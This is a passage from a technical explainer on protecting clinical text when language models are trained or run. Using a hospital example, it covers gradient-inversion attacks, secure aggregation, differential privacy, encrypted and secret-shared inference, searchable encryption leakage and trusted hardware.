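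*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for exactness by replacing the yes-or-no test with a distance that the attack gradually reduces. The attacker, an honest-but-curious server, knows the model and sees one participant's gradient for one batch. The attack was tested on Gemma-3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens. The table shows how well it recovered the original tokens, as a ROUGE-1 percentage, when different amounts of random noise were added to each number in the gradient.

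| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero with any noise. Eight short passages are a small batch, and a hospital that trains on hundreds of notes before sending anything would be harder to attack. But a hospital with little GPU memory may well use batches of eight and send the result after each one.

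The other hospitals can attack too. Hospital A knows the average update, 0.04, and its own, +0.06, so it can calculate the sum of the other two updates as 3 × 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.06. If there were only two hospitals, it could calculate the other's exact update.

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that collects the tokens that occurred, builds candidate sentences from them, and computes the gradient each sentence would have produced. If a sentence's gradient fits the observed gradient, the attack accepts the sentence and subtracts its gradient from the observed one, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

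They tested it on film reviews from four other participants, who each contributed 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word. Later passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. Changing how long the participants trained locally made no difference. With 512 sentences of 8 tokens, the attack still recovered just over 40% of them.

These tests used Pythia-160M, a tiny model, and the attack is fully effective only on models with a similar layout, which most current models don't have. The 100% precision the paper reports holds only for short sentences. On emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong. Still, three hospitals using small batches are close to the conditions in which the attack works well.

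Noise stopped the attack at every level Shrikanth and colleagues tried. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because noise had also stopped DAGER, and TIGER came two years later.

### Adding up the updates in secret

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the total of the updates, not the individual ones. In the classic design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. For example, hospitals A and B might agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 7.

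- A sends 0.06 + 5 + 2 = 7.06.
- B sends −0.06 − 5 + 7 = 1.94.
- C sends 0.12 − 2 − 7 = −8.88.

The three numbers add up to 0.12, and a third of that is 0.04, as before. Real systems draw the secret numbers from such a large range that a masked update looks completely random. They also need a procedure for participants who drop out halfway, because their secret numbers would no longer cancel.

Secure aggregation is popular because the model loses no accuracy. But the combined gradient is still visible, and Shrikanth and colleagues' attack needs only that. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) warns that with few participants, someone may still be able to reconstruct text from the combined gradient. A gradient combined from thousands of phones mixes far more text than one combined from three hospitals.

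*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that even a server that follows the rules can sometimes work out which participant a piece of confidential information came from. A server that breaks the rules can learn one participant's entire update, however many others take part. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), the server does this by sending different models to different participants. It can send Mrs Keller's hospital the real model and the others a version that makes their updates zero, so that the total is her hospital's update.

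*Hear No Evil* (2025) disputes that such manipulation is a serious threat in practice, because participants can check the weights for statistical oddities before they start training. Three hospitals can check for this particular manipulation even more simply, by telephoning each other and comparing checksums of the model they received.

Like encryption, secure aggregation doesn't change what the finished model has memorised about Mrs Keller.

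### Adding noise during training

To limit memorisation, the hospitals have to limit how much any one contribution can change the weights. The usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. With the same three updates and a limit of 0.10, one round goes like this:

1. Clip each contribution. The +0.06 and −0.06 stay as they are, and C's 0.12 becomes 0.10.
2. Average the results: (0.06 − 0.06 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.033.
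3. Add random noise. If the draw is −0.010, the update is 0.023 and the new weight is 0.523.
4. Add the privacy budget spent in this round to the running total.

With many weights, the program clips the length of the whole update instead of each number separately. If the length is 0.12, it multiplies every number by 0.10/0.12. In the notation of Saha and Sinha, with the clipping written out, the noised update is

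(1/L) × (Σ clip(gᵢ) + z)

where gᵢ is one contribution, L is their number, and z is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ × C. C is the clipping limit, and σ, the noise multiplier, sets how large the noise is compared with that limit.

Whether private training is practical depends on the division by L. At σ = 1 and C = 0.10, the noise in the average of three contributions has a standard deviation of 0.058 if each hospital adds its own, and 0.033 if the server adds it once. The update is only 0.033. With 6,500 contributions, the standard deviation of noise added once falls to 0.000015. Three hospitals therefore cannot learn much if they hide a whole hospital's contribution, but they can hide one patient among thousands by clipping each patient's contribution separately.

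Kalikman and colleagues describe their attack in *TIGER* as the first to succeed against federated learning with differential privacy, but they state the noise as a standard deviation, which doesn't determine a privacy budget by itself. If each text's gradient were limited to 1, a common choice, noise of 0.001 would mean σ = 0.001 in the formula and practically no formal protection. The finding is still useful because their model's accuracy on a question-answering test barely fell until the noise passed 0.01, so someone who raises the noise only until accuracy drops could stop at a level that protects very little.

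Private training usually has a second parameter, δ, besides ε. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the odds may change by a factor of at most e^ε, except with a small probability δ. Developers set δ far below one divided by the number of people, often at one in ten billion. They also use programs called privacy accountants, which calculate a much smaller total privacy loss over thousands of rounds than adding up the loss from each round would give.

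If the server adds the noise after receiving clean updates, it can still learn about Mrs Keller from them. *FPLIER* (2026) describes secure aggregation and differential privacy as complementary because secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, while differential privacy limits what the result reveals. The hospitals could use both, with each adding a share of the noise before masking its update.

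Private training protects only the training text. If Mrs Keller comes back next year, the model's privacy budget won't cover her new note. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), a small GPT-2 model trained at ε = 2, 4 or 8 processed 1,500 new texts, and an attacker matched its hidden states to the right text every time.

### One note or one patient

The hospital has to decide whether its privacy budget protects each note or each patient. Suppose Mrs Keller has 12 notes and the hospital trains at ε = 2 per note. Removing one note changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e², or about 7. Removing all 12 can change it by a factor of up to e²⁴, or about 26 billion. To guarantee ε = 2 for her as a patient, the hospital has to clip the combined contribution of all her notes, which generally reduces accuracy.

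The right unit of privacy protection depends on the text. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) protects whole users in a collection of Enron emails but single examples in a collection of mathematical web pages. One person can have many emails or clinical notes in a dataset, so a privacy budget per document protects them less than it seems to. Even a budget per patient covers only that patient's own notes, so if Mr Keller's note says that his wife has hepatitis B, her budget doesn't cover it.

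### Keyboards

The best-known system in daily use is the phone keyboard. People type things they would not want to hand over, and there are enough users that the noise added to protect their privacy has little effect on the combined result. In 2018, Hard and colleagues at Google trained a next-word predictor on users' phones. The same year, McMahan and colleagues showed how to add a privacy guarantee that covers everything a user has typed.

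Google launched its first keyboard model with a formal privacy budget four years later. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) report ε = 8.9 for that model, which was for Spanish in Spain. By early 2024, Google's keyboard, Gboard, had more than 30 such models, with per-user ε from 0.994 to 13.69, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Xu and Zhang consider an ε of 10 reasonable and an ε of 1 strong.

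The 0.994 figure is for the model in Brazil, where Google had a huge number of users. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round, and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. Spain has fewer users, and its model's figure was higher, at 3.42. The models performed at least about as well as their predecessors without differential privacy.

Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that Google had replaced all the older Gboard models trained with federated learning but without the noise used in differential privacy. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), privacy rules had restricted Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard to typing data from 2018 or earlier, and Microsoft adopted differential privacy so that it could train on newer text.

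*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest system, in which the text no longer stays on the phone. Phones upload it in encrypted form, and only programs published in advance can decrypt it, inside protected hardware on Google's servers. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it revised in 2024 to stress the owner's control over the data instead of where the computing happens.

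The same amount of noise protects privacy better when all the text is in one place, because the new system can spread contributions evenly across phones. The old system had to take whichever phones were charging and on WiFi, so some contributed often and others never. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, the new system reduced the maximum number of contributions from any phone from 8 to 3, and increased the minimum gap between a phone's contributions from 561 rounds to 1,822.

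Google tested an English model from the new system on 3.5 million devices per group. Users typed as fast as before and corrected as many words. Daly and colleagues put the budget at 0.215 on a different scale, called zCDP, compared with 0.641 for the previous model, and call it three times smaller. At the same δ as before, the standard conversion gives an ε of at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the previous one. On this more familiar scale, the new budget is more than half the old one and well above the 0.994 in Brazil.

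The new system has only trained small models, with at most 10 million parameters. Models of that size can suggest the next word but cannot summarise a discharge note.

### Language models trained privately from scratch

VaultGemma is a hundred times larger, with one billion parameters. Google trained it with DP-SGD from the first step and released it in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a budget of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with σ = 0.61. To reduce the effect of the noise, each of the 100,000 updates averaged about 518,000 sequences, and training used 2,048 chips.

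The table gives the percentage of correct answers for VaultGemma, for a similar model trained without noise, and for GPT-2 from 2019. VaultGemma's scores also appear in Google's *VaultGemma 1B*, the page that accompanies the model.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
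| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training today produces models about as good as those from ordinary training five years earlier. This slightly overstates their quality on BoolQ, where always answering "yes" would score about 62%. But Gemma 3 has a newer training recipe, so the noise probably accounts for only part of the gap.

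Protecting each sequence separately is a weakness, because a long document can fill several sequences, and Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, each copy with its own privacy budget. Google's own test found no memorisation, but *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't break the guarantee, which never covered repeated text, but it matters for hospitals because doctors routinely copy paragraphs from one note into the next.

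If a hospital privately fine-tunes a public model instead, the privacy budget covers the hospital's notes but not the text used to pretrain the model. The choice of public text affects the result. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* used the private data, under a budget, to choose the mixture of public text for pretraining. At ε = 1, this lowered perplexity on the mathematical pages by roughly 13% compared with an even mixture.

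The noise also makes models less truthful, which is more worrying for a hospital. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them newer than the model's original training data. They then had it write articles on those topics and used another model to check each claim against the original article.

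| Model | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model had learned nothing measurable about these topics. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human raters, but the raters found a bigger gap than it did. Among the better articles, the original supported 54% of the claims from the model trained without noise and 32% at ε = 16. VaultGemma was also less accurate than every ordinary Gemma model tested.

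Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models filled gaps in what they had learned with false statements, probably because noise spreads the probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a separate test, a GPT-2 model trained at ε = 13 or below learned none of 30 invented facts, even those it had processed 900 times.

This is partly what the hospital asked for. Differential privacy doesn't distinguish a rare fact about Mrs Keller from a rare drug interaction, so it suppresses both. A summariser works from the note it is given and relies less on memory, so it may be affected less than these models were, but these tests didn't measure that.

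### Synthetic notes

If the university only needs realistic notes, the hospital could train a generator on the real ones and share its output. Melamud and Shivade tried this in 2019 with clinical notes that already had the names removed. For some tasks, their synthetic notes were nearly as good for training as real ones. They measured the privacy risk by experiment but could not guarantee that the generator would not repeat a real note.

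Training the generator with DP-SGD provides the privacy guarantee. Generating notes afterwards uses no more of the privacy budget, so the hospital can generate as many as it likes, and other developers can train on them in the ordinary way. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes a system called DistilDP that uses this approach to shrink a model, training a small model on text generated by a large private one.

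Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, avoid training altogether. Their method puts each of, say, 100 notes into a separate prompt that asks for a similar text. For every next token, it does the following:

1. The model scores all possible tokens once for each prompt.
2. The program limits the scores to a fixed range, such as −10 to 10, and averages them over the 100 prompts. One note can then shift a score by at most 0.1.
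3. It averages the result with the scores from a prompt that contains no private text, which halves the possible shift to 0.05.
4. It picks a token at random, favouring high scores, and adds it to all the prompts.

A phrase that only Mrs Keller's note supports counts for very little, while a common phrase such as "was admitted with" counts for much more. The hospital doesn't need access to the model's weights for training, but every generated token uses up some of the privacy budget. Bhusal and colleagues therefore see private fine-tuning as the better choice for large volumes of text. If the model runs on someone else's server, that server also receives all 100 notes.

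Google gets some of the benefit of training on private text without using any. It used large public models to generate phone conversations and trained its small keyboard models on these first. This gave a relative improvement of 22.8% in next-word accuracy over training on web pages. Training on real typing under differential privacy still improved the models further. Google has also used small privately trained models to identify the generated conversations that most resemble real ones, and gave those more weight when tuning its proofreading model.

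That method may suit a hospital, which could have a public model generate discharge notes and use its own real notes to choose among them. The results would be better for common illnesses than for rare ones. If one patient's data can hardly change the output, a disease that only one patient has is unlikely to appear in it, except by chance or from the public model's existing knowledge. The generated notes may also contain medical errors, since privately trained models often produce false information.

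### A restricted vocabulary and mixed-up vectors

Two older methods in Sousa and Kern's review try to protect training without noise. In 2020, Alawad and colleagues wanted American cancer registries to share a model that reads pathology reports. Such a model came with a dictionary of every word in its training text, which could include patients' names. They restricted the dictionary so that a registry could share the model without sharing the names.

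This solves a real but narrow problem. A dictionary of ordinary medical English would drop "Keller" but keep "judge", and would probably keep the surname of a patient called Young. Current language models largely avoid the problem because they use a fixed list of word pieces that someone else compiled, but they can still store a name in their weights when it isn't in any list.

TextHide, also from 2020, disguises the vectors that participants train on. It blends each text's vector with those of other texts, then flips the signs of some numbers according to a secret pattern. For example, it might average (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.6) to get (0.3, 0.1), then flip the first number to get (−0.3, 0.1). This is fast and reduces accuracy only slightly, so it seemed an attractive alternative to adding noise.

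Xie and Hong soon broke TextHide, reconstructing private training data from it in *Reconstruction Attack on Instance Encoding for Language Understanding* (2021). Carlini and colleagues had already broken InstaHide, which applies the same idea to images. They also proved limits on what any method of this kind can achieve, because the disguised data has to stay useful for ordinary training, and whatever makes it useful also distinguishes one person's data from another's.

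## Running a model on encrypted or secret-shared text

Private training doesn't protect the new notes that a model processes. Several cryptographic methods let a company's server summarise Mrs Keller's note without the company being able to read it. The choice between them depends on how many organisations the hospital can find that won't collude with each other, and how long its doctors can wait for a summary.

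If two independent companies are willing to help, the hospital can split each note into two meaningless shares and have the companies compute on them together. This takes about a second for a small model and ten seconds or more for a larger one. With only one company, the hospital can encrypt the note and have the company compute on the encrypted text, but a summary may take hours. The hospital can also act as the second party itself, but its machines then have to stay connected throughout the computation.

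### Adding and multiplying shares

In multi-party computation, several parties calculate a joint result from private inputs. It often relies on secret sharing, which splits every number into random-looking parts. Suppose the parties calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of each result. To share the number 7, the hospital gives party A a random number, 58, and party B 49, because 58 + 49 = 107, which ends in 07. It shares 5 in the same way, as 91 and 14. Party A learns nothing about the secret from 58, because it was equally likely to receive that number whatever the secret was.

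To add the two secrets, each party adds its own shares. Party A gets 58 + 91 = 149 and keeps the last two digits, 49. Party B gets 49 + 14 = 63. The two results add up to 112, whose last two digits are the right answer, 12, and the parties exchanged no messages to compute them. Each party can also multiply its share by any number they both know, so if the model's weights are public, the parties can multiply the note's numbers by the weights without communicating.

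Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product 7 × 5 is (58 + 49) × (91 + 14), which includes 58 × 14 and 49 × 91, and each of these needs a number from both parties. The usual solution is a Beaver triple: three numbers a, b and c, with a and b random and c = a × b, that the parties receive as shares beforehand. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, describe how it works. The parties reveal x − a and y − b, which is safe because they use each triple only once, and then calculate

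xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

Here is the calculation for 7 × 5, with a = 30 and b = 62:

| | Party A | Party B | Together, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| b | 17 | 45 | 62 |
| c | 72 | 88 | 60 |
| 7 − a, revealed | 45 | 32 | 77 |
| 5 − b, revealed | 74 | 69 | 43 |
| Product | 51 | 84 | 35 |

For the last row, each party adds its share of c, 77 times its share of b, and 43 times its share of a. Party A also adds 77 × 43.

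The parties had to exchange messages before they could finish. They can do many independent multiplications in one exchange, but a chain of ten, each using the previous result, takes ten exchanges. Real systems use a much larger modulus, such as 2^64, and store fractions as scaled-up whole numbers. After multiplying two of these numbers, they need an extra step to scale the result back down.

### The costly steps

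Most of the work in an ordinary language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Between these multiplications, the model applies activation functions, which change each number according to its size, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ)

An ordinary processor can quickly check whether a number is negative, but when the number is split into two secret shares, even this check takes a special protocol, because neither share alone reveals the sign.

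In 2020, Feng and colleagues worked on this problem for machine translation, using an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word. They designed faster protocols for two activation functions, the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid, e^x / (e^x + 1). The protocols combine ordinary shares, which add up to the secret, with shares that multiply to give it. Exponentials suit this combination because e^(p+q) = e^p × e^q. If the two parties' shares, p and q, add up to x without wrapping round, each party can calculate its factor of e^x alone.

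Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, use a newer technique called function secret sharing. It works roughly like this:

1. Before the note arrives, a dealer picks a random mask r for each number x that will go through such a function. The dealer gives each server a share of r and a key.
2. The servers reveal x + r to each other. This looks random, so it tells them nothing about x.
3. Each server applies its key to x + r. Without further messages, it gets its share of the answers to questions such as "is x negative?", and its share of the coefficients of a simple formula that approximates the function near x.
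4. The servers evaluate that formula on their shares of x, using Beaver triples.

Ma and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million parameters that can classify text but not generate it. With one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor (GPU) per server, their system processed a 128-token text in 1.15 seconds, compared with 1.61 seconds for Sigma, the system they built on. Activation functions, softmax and similar steps accounted for 56% of Sigma's time and 42% of the new system's.

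The 1.15-second time is for servers that are practically next to each other. Ma and colleagues project 9.94 seconds for a fast long-distance link with a 4-millisecond delay. Their formula implies that the servers exchange messages about 1,100 times per text. If the servers were on different continents, with a 100-millisecond delay, they would spend nearly two minutes waiting for messages.

Longer texts and larger models also need far more data. For BERT-Base, each server sent 0.18 GB for 32 tokens and 6.3 GB for 512. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, a 64-token text took 10.6 seconds and used up 160 GB of keys and other prepared material, which the servers can't reuse for the next text. If the dealer sent this material at one gigabyte per second, delivery would take 15 times as long as the computation.

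The bigger problem is that the hospital has to trust the two servers not to combine their shares, which would let them read Mrs Keller's note. Ma and colleagues assume that at most one server is curious. They treat the dealer as an abstraction, but in practice somebody has to be the dealer. The dealer knows r and both servers know x + r, so a dealer who colludes with either server can also recover the note. The hospital therefore needs three organisations that won't collude, unless it creates and delivers the keys itself.

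### Calculating with ciphertexts

Homomorphic encryption needs only one company, which calculates on encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them. In a toy version, the hospital's secret key is 1,000,003. To encrypt 7, the hospital puts a random digit in front of 07 to get 207, adds a random multiple of the key, 4 × 1,000,003, and sends the company the result, 4,000,219. It encrypts 5 as 305 + 9 × 1,000,003 = 9,000,332.

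The company adds the two ciphertexts and returns 13,000,551. The hospital divides this by its key, which leaves a remainder of 512, and the last two digits give the answer, 12. If the company multiplies the ciphertexts instead, the remainder is 63,135 and the answer is 35.

The random digits in front are called noise, and they grow with every step. They were 2 and 3 at first, 5 after the addition and 631 after the multiplication. If the company multiplies the product by itself, the number under the encryption becomes larger than the key. The hospital then decrypts 67 instead of 25, the last two digits of 35 × 35.

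Numbers this small provide no security. Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into a pair of polynomials with very large coefficients and gives approximate results. A CKKS ciphertext allows only a fixed number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it by bootstrapping. Bootstrapping in effect runs the decryption procedure on the ciphertext while everything stays encrypted. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a fastest bootstrap of 7.5 milliseconds on several GPUs, but a language model needs a great many of them.

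CKKS can add, multiply and shift numbers, but it can't divide or calculate an exponential. Developers replace such functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates e^x. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.625, close to the true 1.649, but at x = 4 it gives 13 instead of 54.6. A longer polynomial stays accurate over a wider range, but it needs more multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping.

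Developers therefore have to know in advance how large the numbers inside the model will get. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound under which the necessary degree of the polynomial grows in proportion to the width of the range, so a few unusually large values can slow down the whole calculation. Fan, Chen and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the weights beforehand to spread large values over many positions without changing what the model computes.

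The ranges were set using general text from Wikipedia and the web, with safety margins added because some parts of the model behaved differently on the two collections. If a value falls outside its range, the polynomial's output can be badly wrong, and the server can't detect the error because it can't see the value. A hospital would therefore want to set the ranges again using clinical notes.

Encrypted computation also takes a lot of memory. The server can keep the model's weights unencrypted, but it has to convert them into polynomials. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, this expands Llama-3-8B from about 16 gigabytes to 112 terabytes. They found a repeating structure in the converted weights that lets them store the weights in about a hundredth of that space.

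Zhu and colleagues combine encryption with secret sharing. The company does the large multiplications on ciphertexts, then works with the hospital to compute the activation functions and softmax. To turn an encrypted value into shares, the company adds a random number to it before the hospital decrypts it. If the value is 7 and the company adds 60, the hospital gets 67 and the company keeps −60, or 40 modulo 100. The numbers 67 and 40 are shares of 7. On BERT-Base, the combined method was 3.5 times as fast as THOR, a 2025 system that uses encryption alone, when both ran on the same underlying software.

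### How long encrypted inference takes

Encrypted inference became much faster in 2026. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that divides an encrypted program among several GPUs. The table compares it with THOR, Themis (Fan and colleagues) and Cachemir, a system for generating text. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia data-centre GPUs.

| Task | System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
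| BERT-Base, one text | THOR | one A100 | 602 s |
| BERT-Base, one text | TurboFHE | one A100 | 24.6 s |
| BERT-Base, one text | TurboFHE | eight H100s | 4.94 s |
| Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | Themis | one H100 | 366.4 s |
| Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | TurboFHE | one H100 | 94.5 s |
| Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | TurboFHE | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Llama-3-8B, one token of an answer | Cachemir | GPU | under 100 s |

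The 21.6 seconds is slightly slower than the 20 seconds that You and colleagues cite for Sylph, an earlier system tuned by hand for several GPUs. They don't give the length of the text in the BERT tests.

The hospital could sort 5,000 short notes in about seven hours, at 4.94 seconds each. This may be acceptable for an overnight job if the hospital can get eight H100s.

The Llama times in the 128-token rows cover only the processing of the prompt. To write a summary, the model must then also generate the text one token at a time. An ordinary model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Earlier encrypted systems couldn't easily add to such a cache because they arranged the numbers in their ciphertexts for a text of fixed length.

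*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arrangement that leaves room for new tokens. It ran 67 times as fast as THOR on ordinary processors, but it still took just under 100 seconds per token, so a 100-token summary would take about 2.8 hours.

### Which speeds can be compared

The fastest number in a paper's abstract is a poor basis for choosing a system. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, compared 62 systems published since 2022, which makes 1,891 pairs. For a direct comparison, they required two systems to match on eight points:

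- what the system protects
- whom it trusts
- the type of model and task
- how closely it follows the original model
- which costs it counts
- whether it averages over a batch
- the network it assumes
- whether its developers report enough to check the rest

Only 395 pairs matched on model and task, and only one pair matched on everything. That pair matched because the developers of one system had rebuilt the other. Even so, the two papers differ on whether the total time includes the user's own preparation.

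Averaging over a batch can make the reported time per token much shorter. NEXUS, a system based on homomorphic encryption, averages 52 seconds per token when it processes 32 requests together. A user with a single request would wait about 28 minutes for each token.

By these standards, the hospital can compare TurboFHE with THOR on one A100. Both times are for the same encrypted program with the same settings, so the 24-fold improvement comes from better software. It can also compare FuseFSS with Sigma, because Ma and colleagues ran both on the same machines under the same assumptions. Comparing Themis with TurboFHE on one H100 is less certain. The model and prompt length match, but the polynomials differ, so part of the gap could come from a difference in accuracy.

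FuseFSS, which uses secret sharing, took 1.15 seconds, and TurboFHE, which uses encryption, took 4.94. But FuseFSS needs two servers that don't collude, and its time excludes creating and delivering the keys, so the hospital cannot conclude from these times that secret sharing is four times as fast as encryption.

Das and colleagues also estimated how long each approach would take to produce one token with a 70-billion-parameter model. An ordinary server takes tens of milliseconds.

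| Approach | Published time, 7–13 billion parameters | Estimate, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s | about 115 s |
| Three servers | 164 s | about 27 min |
| Hospital and company, encryption with shares | 832 s | about 2.3 h |
| Encryption alone, one request | about 28 min | about 4 h |

The first row leaves out 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. The last row is probably too pessimistic by now, since it relies on NEXUS, and Cachemir is much faster on a model of eight billion parameters. Nobody in their collection had run a conventional model larger than 13 billion parameters with full cryptographic protection. That limit had not changed since 2024, and the best commercial models are many times larger.

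### Searching encrypted notes

The hospital may only want to store its notes with a company and search them there. Searchable encryption is much cheaper than running a language model on ciphertexts, and it consists of four algorithms:

1. **Key generation.** The hospital creates a secret key.
2. **Encryption.** It encrypts the notes and an index of what they contain, and uploads both.
3. **Token generation.** When a doctor searches for "hepatitis", the hospital's computer uses the key to turn the word into a search token, a code that the company can't read.
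4. **Search.** The company compares the token with the index and returns the encrypted notes that match.

Dai and colleagues extended this in 2019 to search by meaning. Their system turns each note into an embedding and encrypts the embeddings to form the index. It embeds and encrypts the query in the same way. For each note, the company multiplies the numbers in matching positions of the encrypted query and the encrypted embedding, then adds up the results to get their inner product. It returns the notes with the highest scores.

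Disguising the numbers can leave the score unchanged. For example, a note (2, 3) and a query (4, 1) have an inner product of 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. If the hospital secretly multiplies the note's numbers by 5 and 10 and divides the query's by the same amounts, the company receives (10, 30) and (0.8, 0.1), whose inner product is still 10 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.1 = 11.

The company therefore learns how the notes rank for every query. To confuse the company, Dai and colleagues built a second version that adds invented terms to the embeddings and queries, which hides more but makes the search less accurate.

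Even when the encryption is sound, the company can still observe patterns in the queries and their results. *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026) lists the main leaks: which documents a query returns, how many there are, which ones often appear together, and whether someone has made the same query before. Suppose the company knows from public statistics that about 40 of the hospital's 5,000 notes should mention hepatitis B. If a query returns 41 notes, hepatitis B is a good candidate for the search term. By combining several such clues, attackers have matched encrypted queries to words without breaking the encryption. Hiding which documents come back doesn't fully solve the problem, because repeated queries still reveal information. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) extends these attacks to encrypted vector search, a newer method related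 to Dai and colleagues' system.

An attacker can also plant documents, which is called file injection. Suppose someone working with the company sends the hospital a letter containing the word "hepatitis", and the hospital encrypts and uploads it. If a doctor's query later returns that letter, the company can guess what the doctor searched for, and that the other notes in the results probably mention hepatitis too. If it can tell which note is Mrs Keller's, perhaps because the hospital uploaded it on the day she went home, it has learned her diagnosis.

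If every word appears in a different combination of planted letters, the attacker needs only ten letters to tell 1,024 words apart. Liu and Wang (2020) used a language model to write such files, but the results were of such poor quality that both people and an automatic detector could recognise them. Files with a sensible meaning were much harder to detect, and attacks using them succeeded. Current language models write far better than the one they used, so a hospital shouldn't count on spotting planted letters by their style.

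### What the cryptography leaves open

Someone has to receive the answer in readable form. The summary of Mrs Keller's note still includes her hepatitis B diagnosis, and a member of staff can forward it to anyone. The company can also see some details of the computation. Jayashankar and colleagues do not hide the length of the input, the number of tokens in the answer or which model is used. The input's length alone might let the company distinguish a routine visit from a long and complicated stay.

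Most of these schemes also assume that everyone follows the procedure. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 protect only against parties that are honest but curious, and four protect against parties that break the rules. In the addition example, party B could report 64 instead of 63, and the hospital would get 13 instead of 12 without noticing. Homomorphic encryption keeps the note secret but doesn't prove that the answer is right, so a company could save money by running a smaller model than the one the hospital pays for.

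Finally, the provider has to cooperate. The hospital can't encrypt a prompt by itself and send it to an ordinary chat service, which would receive only meaningless numbers. The provider has to rebuild its model around polynomials or find a second operator, and use far more computing time on each request. It also can no longer check prompts for misuse. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest controlling who has access, limiting the number of requests, and checking answers at the point where an authorised user receives them. A provider that finds this too slow or too expensive may still be willing to offer protected hardware.

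## Running a model in hardware the user can check

A company can also run the model on readable text inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner cannot look into. Before sending Mrs Keller's note, the hospital checks which software is running in the TEE. Running the model this way is much faster than computing on encrypted or secret-shared text, but the hospital has to trust the maker of the chip and whoever approved the software.

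### Keeping the owner out

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. The cloud provider controls them through a program called the hypervisor, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor can read everything in their memory.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a guide to the app's message-summarising service, explains how AMD's server processors prevent this. A small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each protected virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. A technician who copied the memory would get only ciphertext, even though the model works on plain text inside the chip.

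Large models also need a GPU. In Meta's service, the virtual machine checks signed evidence from an Nvidia H100 before sending data to the GPU through an encrypted channel. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, but Meta considers that memory hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor and transfers data very fast.

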